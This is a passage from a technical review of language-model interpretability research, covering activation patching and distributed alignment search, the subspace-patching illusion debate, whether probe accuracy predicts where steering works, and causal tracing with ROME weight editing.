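For comparison, Wang and Veitch trained a rank-one edit with access to all heads in all layers. They call this full fine-tuning, although it changes only the attention output matrices. With this edit, the model's answers were nearly always both true and informative, a far better result than with the mean shift. The edit worked almost as well when restricted to the 16 probe-selected heads, which looks like strong evidence that those heads encode truthfulness.

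But random sets of 16 heads often did just as well, even though the same sets had mostly failed with the mean shift. Their earlier failure was therefore due to the edit, and success at the probe-selected heads doesn't show that truthfulness is located there.

Using sixteen heads might make the edit too flexible, so Wang and Veitch also picked 24 single heads at random and trained a separate edit for each. Five matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The choice of head still matters, since the other 19 did less well, but high probe accuracy wasn't necessary for success. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would match full fine-tuning, though with only 24 trials the number could plausibly be from 70 to 430.

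The probe-selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answers. The advantage was smaller than with the mean shift. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter for what the model "knows" rather than for what it writes, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence. The probes were also trained on fixed answers, so the advantage may partly reflect the shared format.

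The experiment covers one concept in one model and doesn't show which part of the edit's extra freedom matters. The rank-one edit differs from the mean shift in both its trained direction and its variable strength. Wang and Veitch mention that a constant could replace a·o, but they didn't test a trained fixed vector at random heads. They also measured the trained edits' side effects mainly through informativeness, so they may have missed differences in how edits at different heads affect unrelated text.

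Whether this is a problem depends on what "located" means. Someone who only wants to change the model's answers can use any head that works. A developer who wants to monitor truthfulness by watching 16 heads needs a stronger claim to be true, that the behaviour can't change unless those heads change. The results with random heads are evidence against that claim.

### Swapping part of an activation

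Some researchers ask the more ambitious question of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm with particular intermediate steps. They use a framework called causal abstraction, whose basic test is the interchange intervention, or activation patching.

The test uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and saves part of an activation, then runs the network on the base with the saved part in place of the original. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives a prediction of the network's new output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps where the prediction is correct.

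The hard part is knowing what to swap, since a variable needn't correspond to particular neurons. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns a rotation of the activation space. After the rotation, it swaps some of the coordinates and rotates back. For a single direction v of length 1, the edit is

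h′ = h_base + [v·(h_source − h_base)]v

Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The network's own weights don't change.

One of the paper's examples is a network that computes "p and q", where both inputs are 0 or 1. It rotates (p,q) by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, and answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the base is (0,1) and the source is (1,1). Copying p from the source to the base should make the answer "true", but copying the first hidden value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which means "false". If we undo the rotation, copy p, and redo the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

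Geiger and colleagues then trained a small network to detect when two pairs of objects either both match or both don't. They hypothesized that it first computes whether the objects in each pair match. In the first layer, the best swap of whole neurons found by brute-force search agreed with this algorithm 60% of the time, compared with 100% for DAS and 50% for chance.

Even a perfect score can leave it unclear which variable the model stores. In the language model BERT, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second rotation split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The model had stored the two words, from which a later layer could compute the relation.

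Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to random networks that performed at chance on the equality task. In small networks, DAS couldn't raise the interchange accuracy. The accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because the larger layer gave DAS many more random mechanisms to search over.

### Any algorithm in almost any network

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network under five assumptions:

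- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer gives different activations to different inputs. The paper proves that this holds with probability 1 for randomly initialised transformers, if we ignore rounding.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the order of the network's layers, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
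- The network solves the task.

A simple case shows how such a map can exist. Suppose a network correctly completes sentences with "is" or "are", and we want to show that it uses the number of letters in the sentence. We write an algorithm that first computes whether this number is even, then gives the right verb if the computed value is correct and the wrong verb otherwise. In normal use, the value is always correct, so the algorithm always gives the right verb, just like the network.

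Suppose the map turns each activation into two numbers, one for whether the letter count is even and one that identifies the sentence. If we swap the first number between an even and an odd sentence, we get a combination that no real sentence produces. Nothing determines which activation this combination should correspond to, so we choose one that makes the network give the wrong verb. Every swap then agrees with the algorithm, even if the network never used the letter count.

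The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They used reversible networks, which are nonlinear but exactly invertible. On the equality task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first, while nonlinear maps were nearly perfect in all three. The choice of map would change a researcher's conclusion about where the network represents equality. With a random network, the most complex map had an interchange accuracy of over 80%.

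They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm first determines the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached nearly 100% interchange accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest of these models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training.

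Trained maps are less powerful in practice than the theorem suggests. In the equality task, one hypothetical variable, the identity of the first object, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small. In the language task, a map trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with new names.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Restricting the map to rotations rules out the construction with the letter count, but rotations can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden values. The network turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and computes

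output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The signal passes through h₃, and swapping h₃ with its value for another input x′ changes the output to x′. But so does a swap along (1,1,0)/√2, which leaves h₃ alone. It produces the hidden values

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is again x′. The value h₁ depends on the input but has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The value h₂ can affect the output but is normally always zero, so they call it dormant. The swap picks up the difference between the inputs from h₁ and uses it to activate h₂.

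They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small with sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the position of the repeated name to later heads, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. DAS nevertheless found a direction in this MLP that seemed to encode the name's position. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values and 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected.

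In the table, the preference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What the swap replaces | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
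| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, so the learned direction has an effect that the whole MLP doesn't. Most of the direction's effect disappeared without its disconnected part. (For the residual stream, "disconnected" means invisible to the three later heads that matter most for this task.) Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect when the MLP had random weights.

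They found the same pattern in factual recall and suggest that it explains why a weight edit can change a fact at a layer where the model doesn't seem to store it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Activations naturally vary along directions that the next matrix ignores, so even a direction that represents a variable well will usually have a disconnected part, and finding one doesn't show that anything is wrong.

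Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the three-value network. Its output weights are (0,2,1), so the direction the network uses, (0,0,1), splits into (0,0.4,0.2), which affects the output, and (0,−0.4,0.8), which doesn't. They calculate that swapping only the part that affects the output has 20% of the original effect, so even the right direction would count as an illusion under the test.

However, this figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define their swaps along a direction of length 1. If we rescale the connected part to length 1, it has the full effect, and the right direction passes the test. But the illusory direction also passes, because its connected part points the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the right direction does. The test can't identify the illusory direction in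 this network with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's broader point.

Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the hidden values can make the illusory direction take the role of the real one. They argue that real models are different, because the rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden values with the residual stream.

The two groups also disagree about the results for GPT-2. Wu and colleagues consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, given that the model gets over 90% of the sentences right. The preference can also fall by a large percentage without changing the answer. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the model still chooses the right name. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that models often combine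 several components, and that three components with effects of almost 50% each would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that, in the experiment on facts, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may not work for any others.

The two groups largely agree on where GPT-2 represents the name's position. Wu and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that worked well, with an interchange accuracy of 70%, compared with only 4% in the MLP. They mainly disagree about whether the small effect in the MLP is misleading or just weak.

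### Reading along one direction and writing along another

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found much larger misleading effects with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A swap along one rotated direction v measures the difference between source and base along v and also moves the activation along v, whereas a general invertible linear map lets a swap measure along one direction and move the activation along another.

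Suppose that d separates two classes of inputs and that pushing along s controls the output. For simplicity, let both have length 1 and be perpendicular. A suitable linear map gives the edit

h′ = h_base + [(s + c·d)·(h_source − h_base)]s

The coordinate of h′ along s is then

s·h_source + c[d·(h_source − h_base)]

If source and base come from different classes, a large enough c pushes this coordinate past the threshold where the output changes. If they come from the same class, c must be small enough that scatter along d doesn't change the output by accident. Some value of c meets both conditions if each class is compact along d. The paper's theorem requires this, but it doesn't require the network to have a connection between d and s. A rotation can also combine d and s, but with equal weights it passes on only half the difference along d.

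Wang and Veitch's rank-one edit has a similar form, since it measures along *a* and moves along *b*. Its success shows that moving along *b* can influence the output, but the network may not normally use what is measured along *a* to produce that movement.

*Parasite Features* tests this with a rule that no English language model should follow: singular verbs after masculine subjects and plural verbs after feminine ones. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the researchers used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates to find a "feature" through which the subject's gender controlled the verb's number. It also worked on sentences they hadn't used for training.

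A more plausible hypothesis failed in the same way. When adding 27 and 64, Llama-3.1-8B might compute a variable for carrying the one, and changing it should turn 91 into 81. Rotations alone couldn't find this variable, but the more flexible map did. The researchers then deleted the two dimensions that supposedly held the carry variable. The model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random dimensions. Later layers may have compensated, and the model may also represent the carry in a nonlinear form elsewhere.

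### How much freedom should the edit have?

If the edit is too restricted, it may miss a variable that the network uses. In the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, swapping linear subspaces almost never worked, but an edit that matched the networks' nonlinear code usually did. It is less clear how often linear edits miss variables in large language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of a pretrained language model with a causal variable in nonlinear form. If the edit is too flexible, it finds variables everywhere, whether or not the network uses them.

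One response is to prefer simple maps and accept a complex one only if it does much better. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that researchers had the same debate about probes and never agreed on how to trade accuracy against complexity. In its language experiment, the scores of linear maps followed the model's own progress on the task much more closely than those of nonlinear maps, which makes linear maps look more trustworthy. The paper acknowledges that this intuition lacks a formal justification, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

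Testing on new inputs is more clearly useful. It exposed the nonlinear maps that depended on particular names, and would answer the reply's objection about single pairs of facts. But it can't rule out a parasite feature, because gender and verb number are both real features that carry over to new sentences, even though the model lacks a rule connecting them.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes three structural limits. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to a separate group of variables in the system, the test must penalise maps that ignore real causal influences, and researchers should change several variables at once to reveal interactions. The paper says these measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

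Researchers can avoid having to define complexity by using controls, which measure what a given kind of edit can do where it shouldn't work. For a claim about a location, they can train the same edit at random locations, as Wang and Veitch did. For a claim about an algorithm, they can train the same map on a random network. But a random network isn't always a fair comparison. The two smallest Pythia models were easier to align with the algorithm before training than after, perhaps because training had made information about the input harder to extract.

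A nonsense rule, such as the one linking gender to verb number, is a better control in this respect because it uses the trained model itself. If a map can make the model appear to follow that rule, the map's success with a sensible rule is weak evidence that the model follows the sensible rule.

Researchers can also check where the unedited activations lie. When *Parasite Features* aligned the ordinary rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs. For the parasite features, the two classes were well separated, but along a different direction from the one that changed the output. The angle between those two directions isn't decisive on its own. For conflicting instructions, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the Fisher direction and the difference in means were almost perpendicular,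 although both came from the same two classes.

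## Does probe accuracy predict where steering works?

High probe accuracy doesn't reliably predict where steering will work. Trained probes are often almost perfect at layers where steering has no effect, or for concepts that no tested vector can change. Two other measures are better predictors: how accurately the concept can be decoded with the model's own output matrix, and how far apart the classes are relative to their spread. Both correlate strongly with steering success, but mostly in tests where the model only has to pick a one-token answer.

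### Choosing a layer

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa compares a trained logistic probe with the logit lens, which needs no training. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to an activation from the middle of the network, as if it came from the last layer. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The lens's accuracy is the share of prompts for which the right answer scores highest. Random guessing would have an accuracy of almost zero because the vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens.

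Billa tested five kinds of prompts with one-token answers, such as "2 + 5 =" and "Paris is the capital of", in the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. For each kind, Billa picked one answer and took the difference in means between prompts with that answer and all the others. The steering effect is how much adding this vector to the other prompts raises the answer's probability.

The logistic probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. The lens's accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24, where steering also began to work. The table shows the steering effect at the layer each method would choose.

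| Prompts | Best layer of all | Highest lens accuracy | Highest probe accuracy | Always layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 | 0.350 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.066 |

Choosing the steering layer by probe accuracy failed badly only for sequences, and always steering at layer 24 worked nearly as well as choosing the layer by lens accuracy. For geography, choosing by lens accuracy also works only if the final layer is excluded, because lens accuracy was highest there but steering had almost no effect.

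The probe's 93% accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds. If the probe had to separate the chosen answer from all others, as the steering vector does, then always guessing "no" would be right for 98% of sequence prompts, 90% of geography prompts and 88% of arithmetic prompts. Billa's explanation is that logistic regression can separate almost any two groups in 2,304 dimensions. That would explain high accuracy on training examples, but the paper reports cross-validated accuracy.

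Agreement among activation differences is another guide to the right layer. Robertson and colleagues measured it at the last token of the prompt and searched only the 15 layers where it was highest. On average, this search needed 40% fewer trials to get within 5% of the best result. The best layer varied a lot between concepts.

### Nonlinear, or just not aligned with the output?

Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct activations before they reach the output matrix. For geography, this raised the best accuracy from 28% to 100%. For sequences, accuracy reached 91% at layer 5, where the plain lens scored zero. Billa calls concepts at such layers "nonlinearly encoded" and suggests that nonlinear methods might steer them.

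But the logistic probe is linear, and it was over 93% accurate at the same layers. If we take that figure at face value, the information is linearly readable there, just not by the output matrix. The paper's other description, "not aligned with the output", is better.

The gap between the plain lens and the corrected one can't settle whether the encoding is nonlinear, because the correction is trained as well as nonlinear. A fair comparison would train a linear correction on the same labels. The closest thing in the paper is the tuned lens, an affine correction trained on general text. It raised accuracy for geography at layer 22 from 26% to 70% and made answers readable two to five layers earlier. Billa takes the remaining gap as evidence of nonlinear encoding, but a linear correction trained on these concepts might have closed it. The logistic probe doesn't prove that everything is linear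 either, because a yes-or-no classification is easier than finding the right token among 256,000.

Alignment also explains why the lens predicts steering. Let C stand for the final normalisation and the output matrix together. If C is roughly linear, then

C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v)

and steering with v changes the target token's score by roughly its entry in C(v). For the pair "Europe" and "Asia", the target token had the third-highest entry in the vocabulary, and steering raised its probability by 0.198. For "even" and "odd", the target ranked about 15,000th and the effect was only 0.006, even though the lens was 27% accurate.

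This argument leaves out the layers between the edit and the output, so it applies best to late layers. But at late layers, little computation remains before the output matrix, so the lens nearly measures the steering effect itself.

### Which concepts respond to steering?

Across the original kinds of prompts, lens accuracy didn't show which concepts were worth steering. Its rank correlation with steering effect was 0.18 (p = 0.54). Billa attributes this to differences in prompt format, group size and the number of possible answers. To remove these differences, Billa used consistent templates to build 25 families of prompts with two answers each, such as "hot" and "cold". Across the 24 families suitable for steering, the correlation between the highest lens accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model.

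Part of this correlation is a floor effect. When the lens can't read a concept at any layer, steering almost never works, so these concepts are at the bottom of both rankings. Among concepts with lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. It remained between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models, but each had at most 14 such concepts. The lens therefore seems better at ruling concepts out than at ranking the rest. People who want to steer a new concept rarely have matched templates, so the null result may be closer to their situation.

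The lens also needs a one-token answer, which behaviours such as honesty and sycophancy don't have. For refusal, Billa instead measured how well the steering direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in a small Llama model. At layers 0 to 2, it separated 65–88% of them and steering didn't work. From layer 8 on, both separation and steering effect were high, and the overall correlation between the two was 0.945. So a detector's accuracy can predict where steering works when it varies between layers instead of being near its maximum everywhere.

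### A measure without a ceiling

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a signal-to-noise ratio, which has no maximum:

|δ|² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

Here δ is the difference in means, and the total variance is summed over all coordinates. This ratio can keep rising after the classes stop overlapping, when AUROC is already at its maximum. Steerability is how quickly the logit difference between two answers changes with steering strength. Across 38 multiple-choice datasets, the ratio correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82 in each of six models. The overall correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for differences between layers or between datasets.

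In synthetic data where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew a concept's true direction, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched that direction. A low ratio may therefore mean that noise made the estimated vector inaccurate, rather than that the concept is hard to steer.

Some of the correlation may come from the length of the steering vector. The ratio's numerator is that length squared, so unless the experiments rescaled the vectors, a longer one would both raise the ratio and shift the activations further at the same steering strength. But length probably doesn't explain all of the correlation, because the agreement between individual differences and their mean, which doesn't depend on length, predicted steerability almost as well. It is less clear whether separation predicts steering in free text, where Bas and Novak found almost no correlation between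 steering and the raw gap between the classes.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) takes another approach, using activations from the first few steps of steered text to predict how steering will turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its predictions scored about 0.80 for familiar concepts and 0.72 for new ones.

### Invented entities and output format

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 on, a logistic probe distinguished invented from real entities with an AUROC of 1.000. The difference in means also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often.

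Galeone and colleagues also built directions from the output matrix, which has one row per token. Adding a token's row to the activation makes that token more likely. Their detection direction is the average row for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" minus the average row for confident ones such as "The". Their refusal direction is the average row for words such as "cannot" minus the average row for words such as "Yes". The cosine between these two directions was 0.12, and the cosine between the refusal direction and the difference in means was −0.06.

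Even so, pushing along the detection direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. On a smaller set of 20 invented entities, it raised refusals from 60% to 85%, while the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction raised them to 80%. The detection direction therefore steered about as well as the refusal direction, though the two are almost perpendicular. The difference-in-means detector failed to steer.

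Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On a harder set of questions, steering along the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions, such as a treaty that never existed. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. They compared the rotated direction only with no steering, so it is unclear whether the rotation itself helped.

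A single direction could both detect and edit the output format. When asked for JSON, Gemma always wrapped it in code-block markers. Subtracting the row for the markers from the row for an opening brace gave a direction that distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output. Adding this direction removed the markers every time, while none of 100 random directions did. This is an easy case, because the format depends on a single token and the direction comes from that token's row. Even here, the difference in means between the two formats was nearly perpendicular to the direction that worked.

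### Medical mistakes and other failures to steer

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's mistakes on medical exam questions. Liu focused on mistakes on questions that the model answers correctly in at least six out of ten attempts. A probe distinguished these mistakes from the model's other mistakes with 71.6% accuracy, only 5 percentage points better than always guessing the more common kind. Accuracy was higher, at 81.5%, for distinguishing them from correct answers.

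Liu tested 29 versions of fixed linear steering, using differences in means, probe weights, several layers at once and subspaces of up to five dimensions. None reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 questions. The three versions that Liu examined more closely changed 38–56% of the answers, so the edits weren't simply too weak. The probe's confidence on a question was also uncorrelated (−0.002) with how steering affected that question.

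Part of the reason may be that the probe reads the last token of a finished answer, while steering has to act as the model is still writing. Before the model had written anything, a probe could predict this kind of mistake with only 54.4% accuracy, against 50% for chance. The right answer also differs from question to question, so a single vector may not be able to make answers "more correct". A trained nonlinear edit did gain 2.8 percentage points, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104.

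A probe was still useful for deciding when to trust the model. Liu trained one to predict whether an answer was correct. Its AUROC on the test questions was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five other uncertainty measures. Accuracy on the 60% of answers that the probe rated highest was 72.3%, which is 5.5 percentage points higher than on all answers.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after settling a gain or loss than while it exists only on paper. In Gemma 3 4B, the difference in means at layer 18 distinguished the two situations, even in new prompts. But steering with this vector never changed the median bet, and the average bet rose slightly whether they added or subtracted it. Without steering, the model's bets didn't follow the human pattern, so the model may never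 have connected this distinction with risk.

Other studies report similar failures. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), a linear probe identified the audience's expertise almost perfectly, but steering along the probe's direction had no effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction to make answers correct more often, including probe weights, the probe's gradient and three trained adapters. None consistently helped on new questions, although the tests were small.

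### Rankings across 500 concepts

Individual cases can't show how common the gap is, because a surprising failure is more publishable than an expected success. In AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues tested each method on 500 concepts at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. They scored steered text from 0 to 2, combining the presence of the concept, fluency and how well the text followed the instruction. They used separate prompts to choose the best steering strength for each method and concept.

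Two of the methods use sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

| Source of the vector | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature with the highest AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
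| Vector trained only for steering | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Main component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Autoencoder feature with a matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Main component of activations with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The difference in means and the probe are equally good detectors, but the difference in means steers more than twice as well. Choosing an autoencoder feature by its AUROC instead of its description greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between detection and steering is 0.29. These results don't conflict with Billa's, because they compare ways of finding a vector, whereas Billa compared layers and concepts. Prompting scored 0.894, better than any of these vectors.

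### Output language

Linear probes can often read a text's language from a model's activations, and steering can control it well. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, Srivastav found the principal components of the activations, picked the one that best separated two languages, and steered along it.

At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese raised the share of Chinese characters from almost zero to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering from Chinese to English reduced the share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random vector left it at 86.6%.

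The best layers for steering still varied. In the same model, steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23, while steering from English to Spanish also worked well at layers 5 to 7. Strong steering in the last quarter of a network often made the text repetitive. At the same strength, steering along the principal component worked about twice as well as steering along the difference in means between English and Chinese.

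Srivastav also checked the side effects on 200 easy science questions. Moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese on 98% of them but reduced its accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%. Most of this loss came from badly formatted answers, and 92.5% of the valid answers were correct. Strong steering produced no valid answers.

### Why the angle between two directions predicts little

In high dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The squared coordinates of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in d dimensions each averages 1/d. The cosine between this vector and any fixed direction has the same distribution as a single coordinate, so its typical size is 1/√d. For Gemma 2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions, this is about 0.02.

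The cosine of 0.12 between Galeone and colleagues' two directions is therefore too large to be chance. They found values from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models and consider this a consistent property of language models. But the token lists for the two directions overlap. "I" counts in favour of both directions and "The" counts against both, while "It" counts for one and against the other. If the rows for different tokens were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11.

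A concept also has many good detectors and many good steering vectors. We can change a probe's weights along any direction in which the activations don't vary, and it will separate the classes just as well. Galeone and colleagues' two detectors were both nearly perfect, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. We can also change a steering vector along any direction that doesn't affect the later layers without changing its effect. The cosine between a detector and a steering vector compares only one of each, and other equally good choices might give a very different value.

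Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the second point formally. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation. For small strengths α, adding αv changes the scores by about αJv. If Ju = 0 for some vector u, then

J(v + u) = Jv

and both v and v + u have the same effect. If v has length 1 and u is perpendicular to it with length 10, the cosine between v and v + u is only 0.10. The output then can't tell us which of these vectors represents the concept.

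It is less clear that such vectors exist in the residual stream. J depends on the prompt, so u would have to satisfy Ju = 0 for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of ignored directions from how little the activations vary along them. A probe can change along a low-variance direction with little effect on its predictions, but steering along that direction may still change the model's output. In their tests, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the next-token scores by 54–105% as much as steering did. The MLP in GPT-2 Small described earlier is a clearer example of ignored directions, because at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output.

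Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered with two vectors for each of five traits, the difference in means and a principal component. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but classifiers scored the resulting texts similarly. This fits the idea that many vectors can have similar effects on one trait, but similar scores could also mean that neither vector changed the trait much.

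Cosines can still be useful within a family of related vectors, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. But a low cosine with one known steering vector doesn't show that a direction can't steer.

### Controls for a fair test

To compare a probe's direction with another steering vector, researchers should match the side effects of the two vectors, because vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. They should also search the same layers and strengths for both and test the chosen settings on new prompts. Srivastav matched only the length, and AXBENCH used the best strength for each method, though it does penalise text that is less fluent or ignores the instruction.

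Random directions are an easy control to beat, since most of them may barely affect the behaviour. Directions for unrelated concepts are harder to beat, and Galeone and colleagues used ten of these as well as 100 random directions. Claims about where steering works also need Wang and Veitch's control, which applies the same edit at randomly chosen attention heads.

It also helps to test both adding and subtracting the vector. If both move the behaviour the same way, as with Walsh and Barkett's average bets, the change is probably a general disturbance. When steering fails, researchers should check that the same code can steer something else, as Liu did with refusal.

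Ablation tests whether the model normally uses a direction by deleting it, as in amnesic probing. In Qwen 3.5-2B, deleting the language direction at early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters close to 89%, while deleting it at the last layer reduced the share to 17.6%. The model may still use language information at the earlier layers, because deleting a principal component doesn't generally equalise the class means, and later layers may restore what the edit removed. Researchers should therefore also refit probes at the edited layer and at later ones.

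Damage from ablation is also hard to interpret. When Liu deleted the difference-in-means direction between correct answers and the mistakes under study, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, whereas deleting random directions raised it by an average of 0.3. The model may need this direction to reason correctly, or the direction may overlap with others that it needs. A version that accounted for within-class covariance reduced accuracy by 2.1 points, a drop that wasn't statistically significant.

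## Does locating a fact predict where a weight edit succeeds?

Causal tracing, the standard method for locating a fact in a model, is almost no help in predicting which layer to edit to change the model's answer. Editing methods can usually override the answer from many layers, including ones where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Location may matter more for whether the change lasts when the question is reworded or the model is trained further, but recent tests give conflicting results on how much.

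### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The method runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The model can no longer identify the subject properly and usually loses the answer.
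3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one clean activation, at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

The tracing effect of that activation is how much the probability of "Seattle" rises from the second run to the third. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which activations can restore the answer.

Corruption lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the outputs of feed-forward blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall the fact as the model processes the end of the subject's name. They also conjectured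 that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

A tracing effect shows that an activation can influence the output, which a probe's accuracy does not. But tracing measures this influence by restoring an activation while the model runs on a damaged input, not by changing a weight.

### ROME: a new value at one key

The same paper introduced rank-one model editing, or ROME. A feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinearity, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. ROME changes only W, which it treats as a linear memory. The input to W is a vector k, called the key, which identifies the subject. The output Wk, called the value, contains the information the block retrieves about the subject.

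To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME uses a key k\* and a new value v\*. The key is the average of k at the subject's last token, over about 50 short random texts placed before the name. The value is a block output optimized by gradient descent to make the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

ROME then looks for the smallest change to W that turns k\* into v\*, where "smallest" means the least average squared change in the outputs for ordinary keys. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. The solution is

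W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*·C⁻¹k\*)

Multiplying by k\* gives exactly v\*, which is the whole guarantee. For any other key k, the output changes by the same vector, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by

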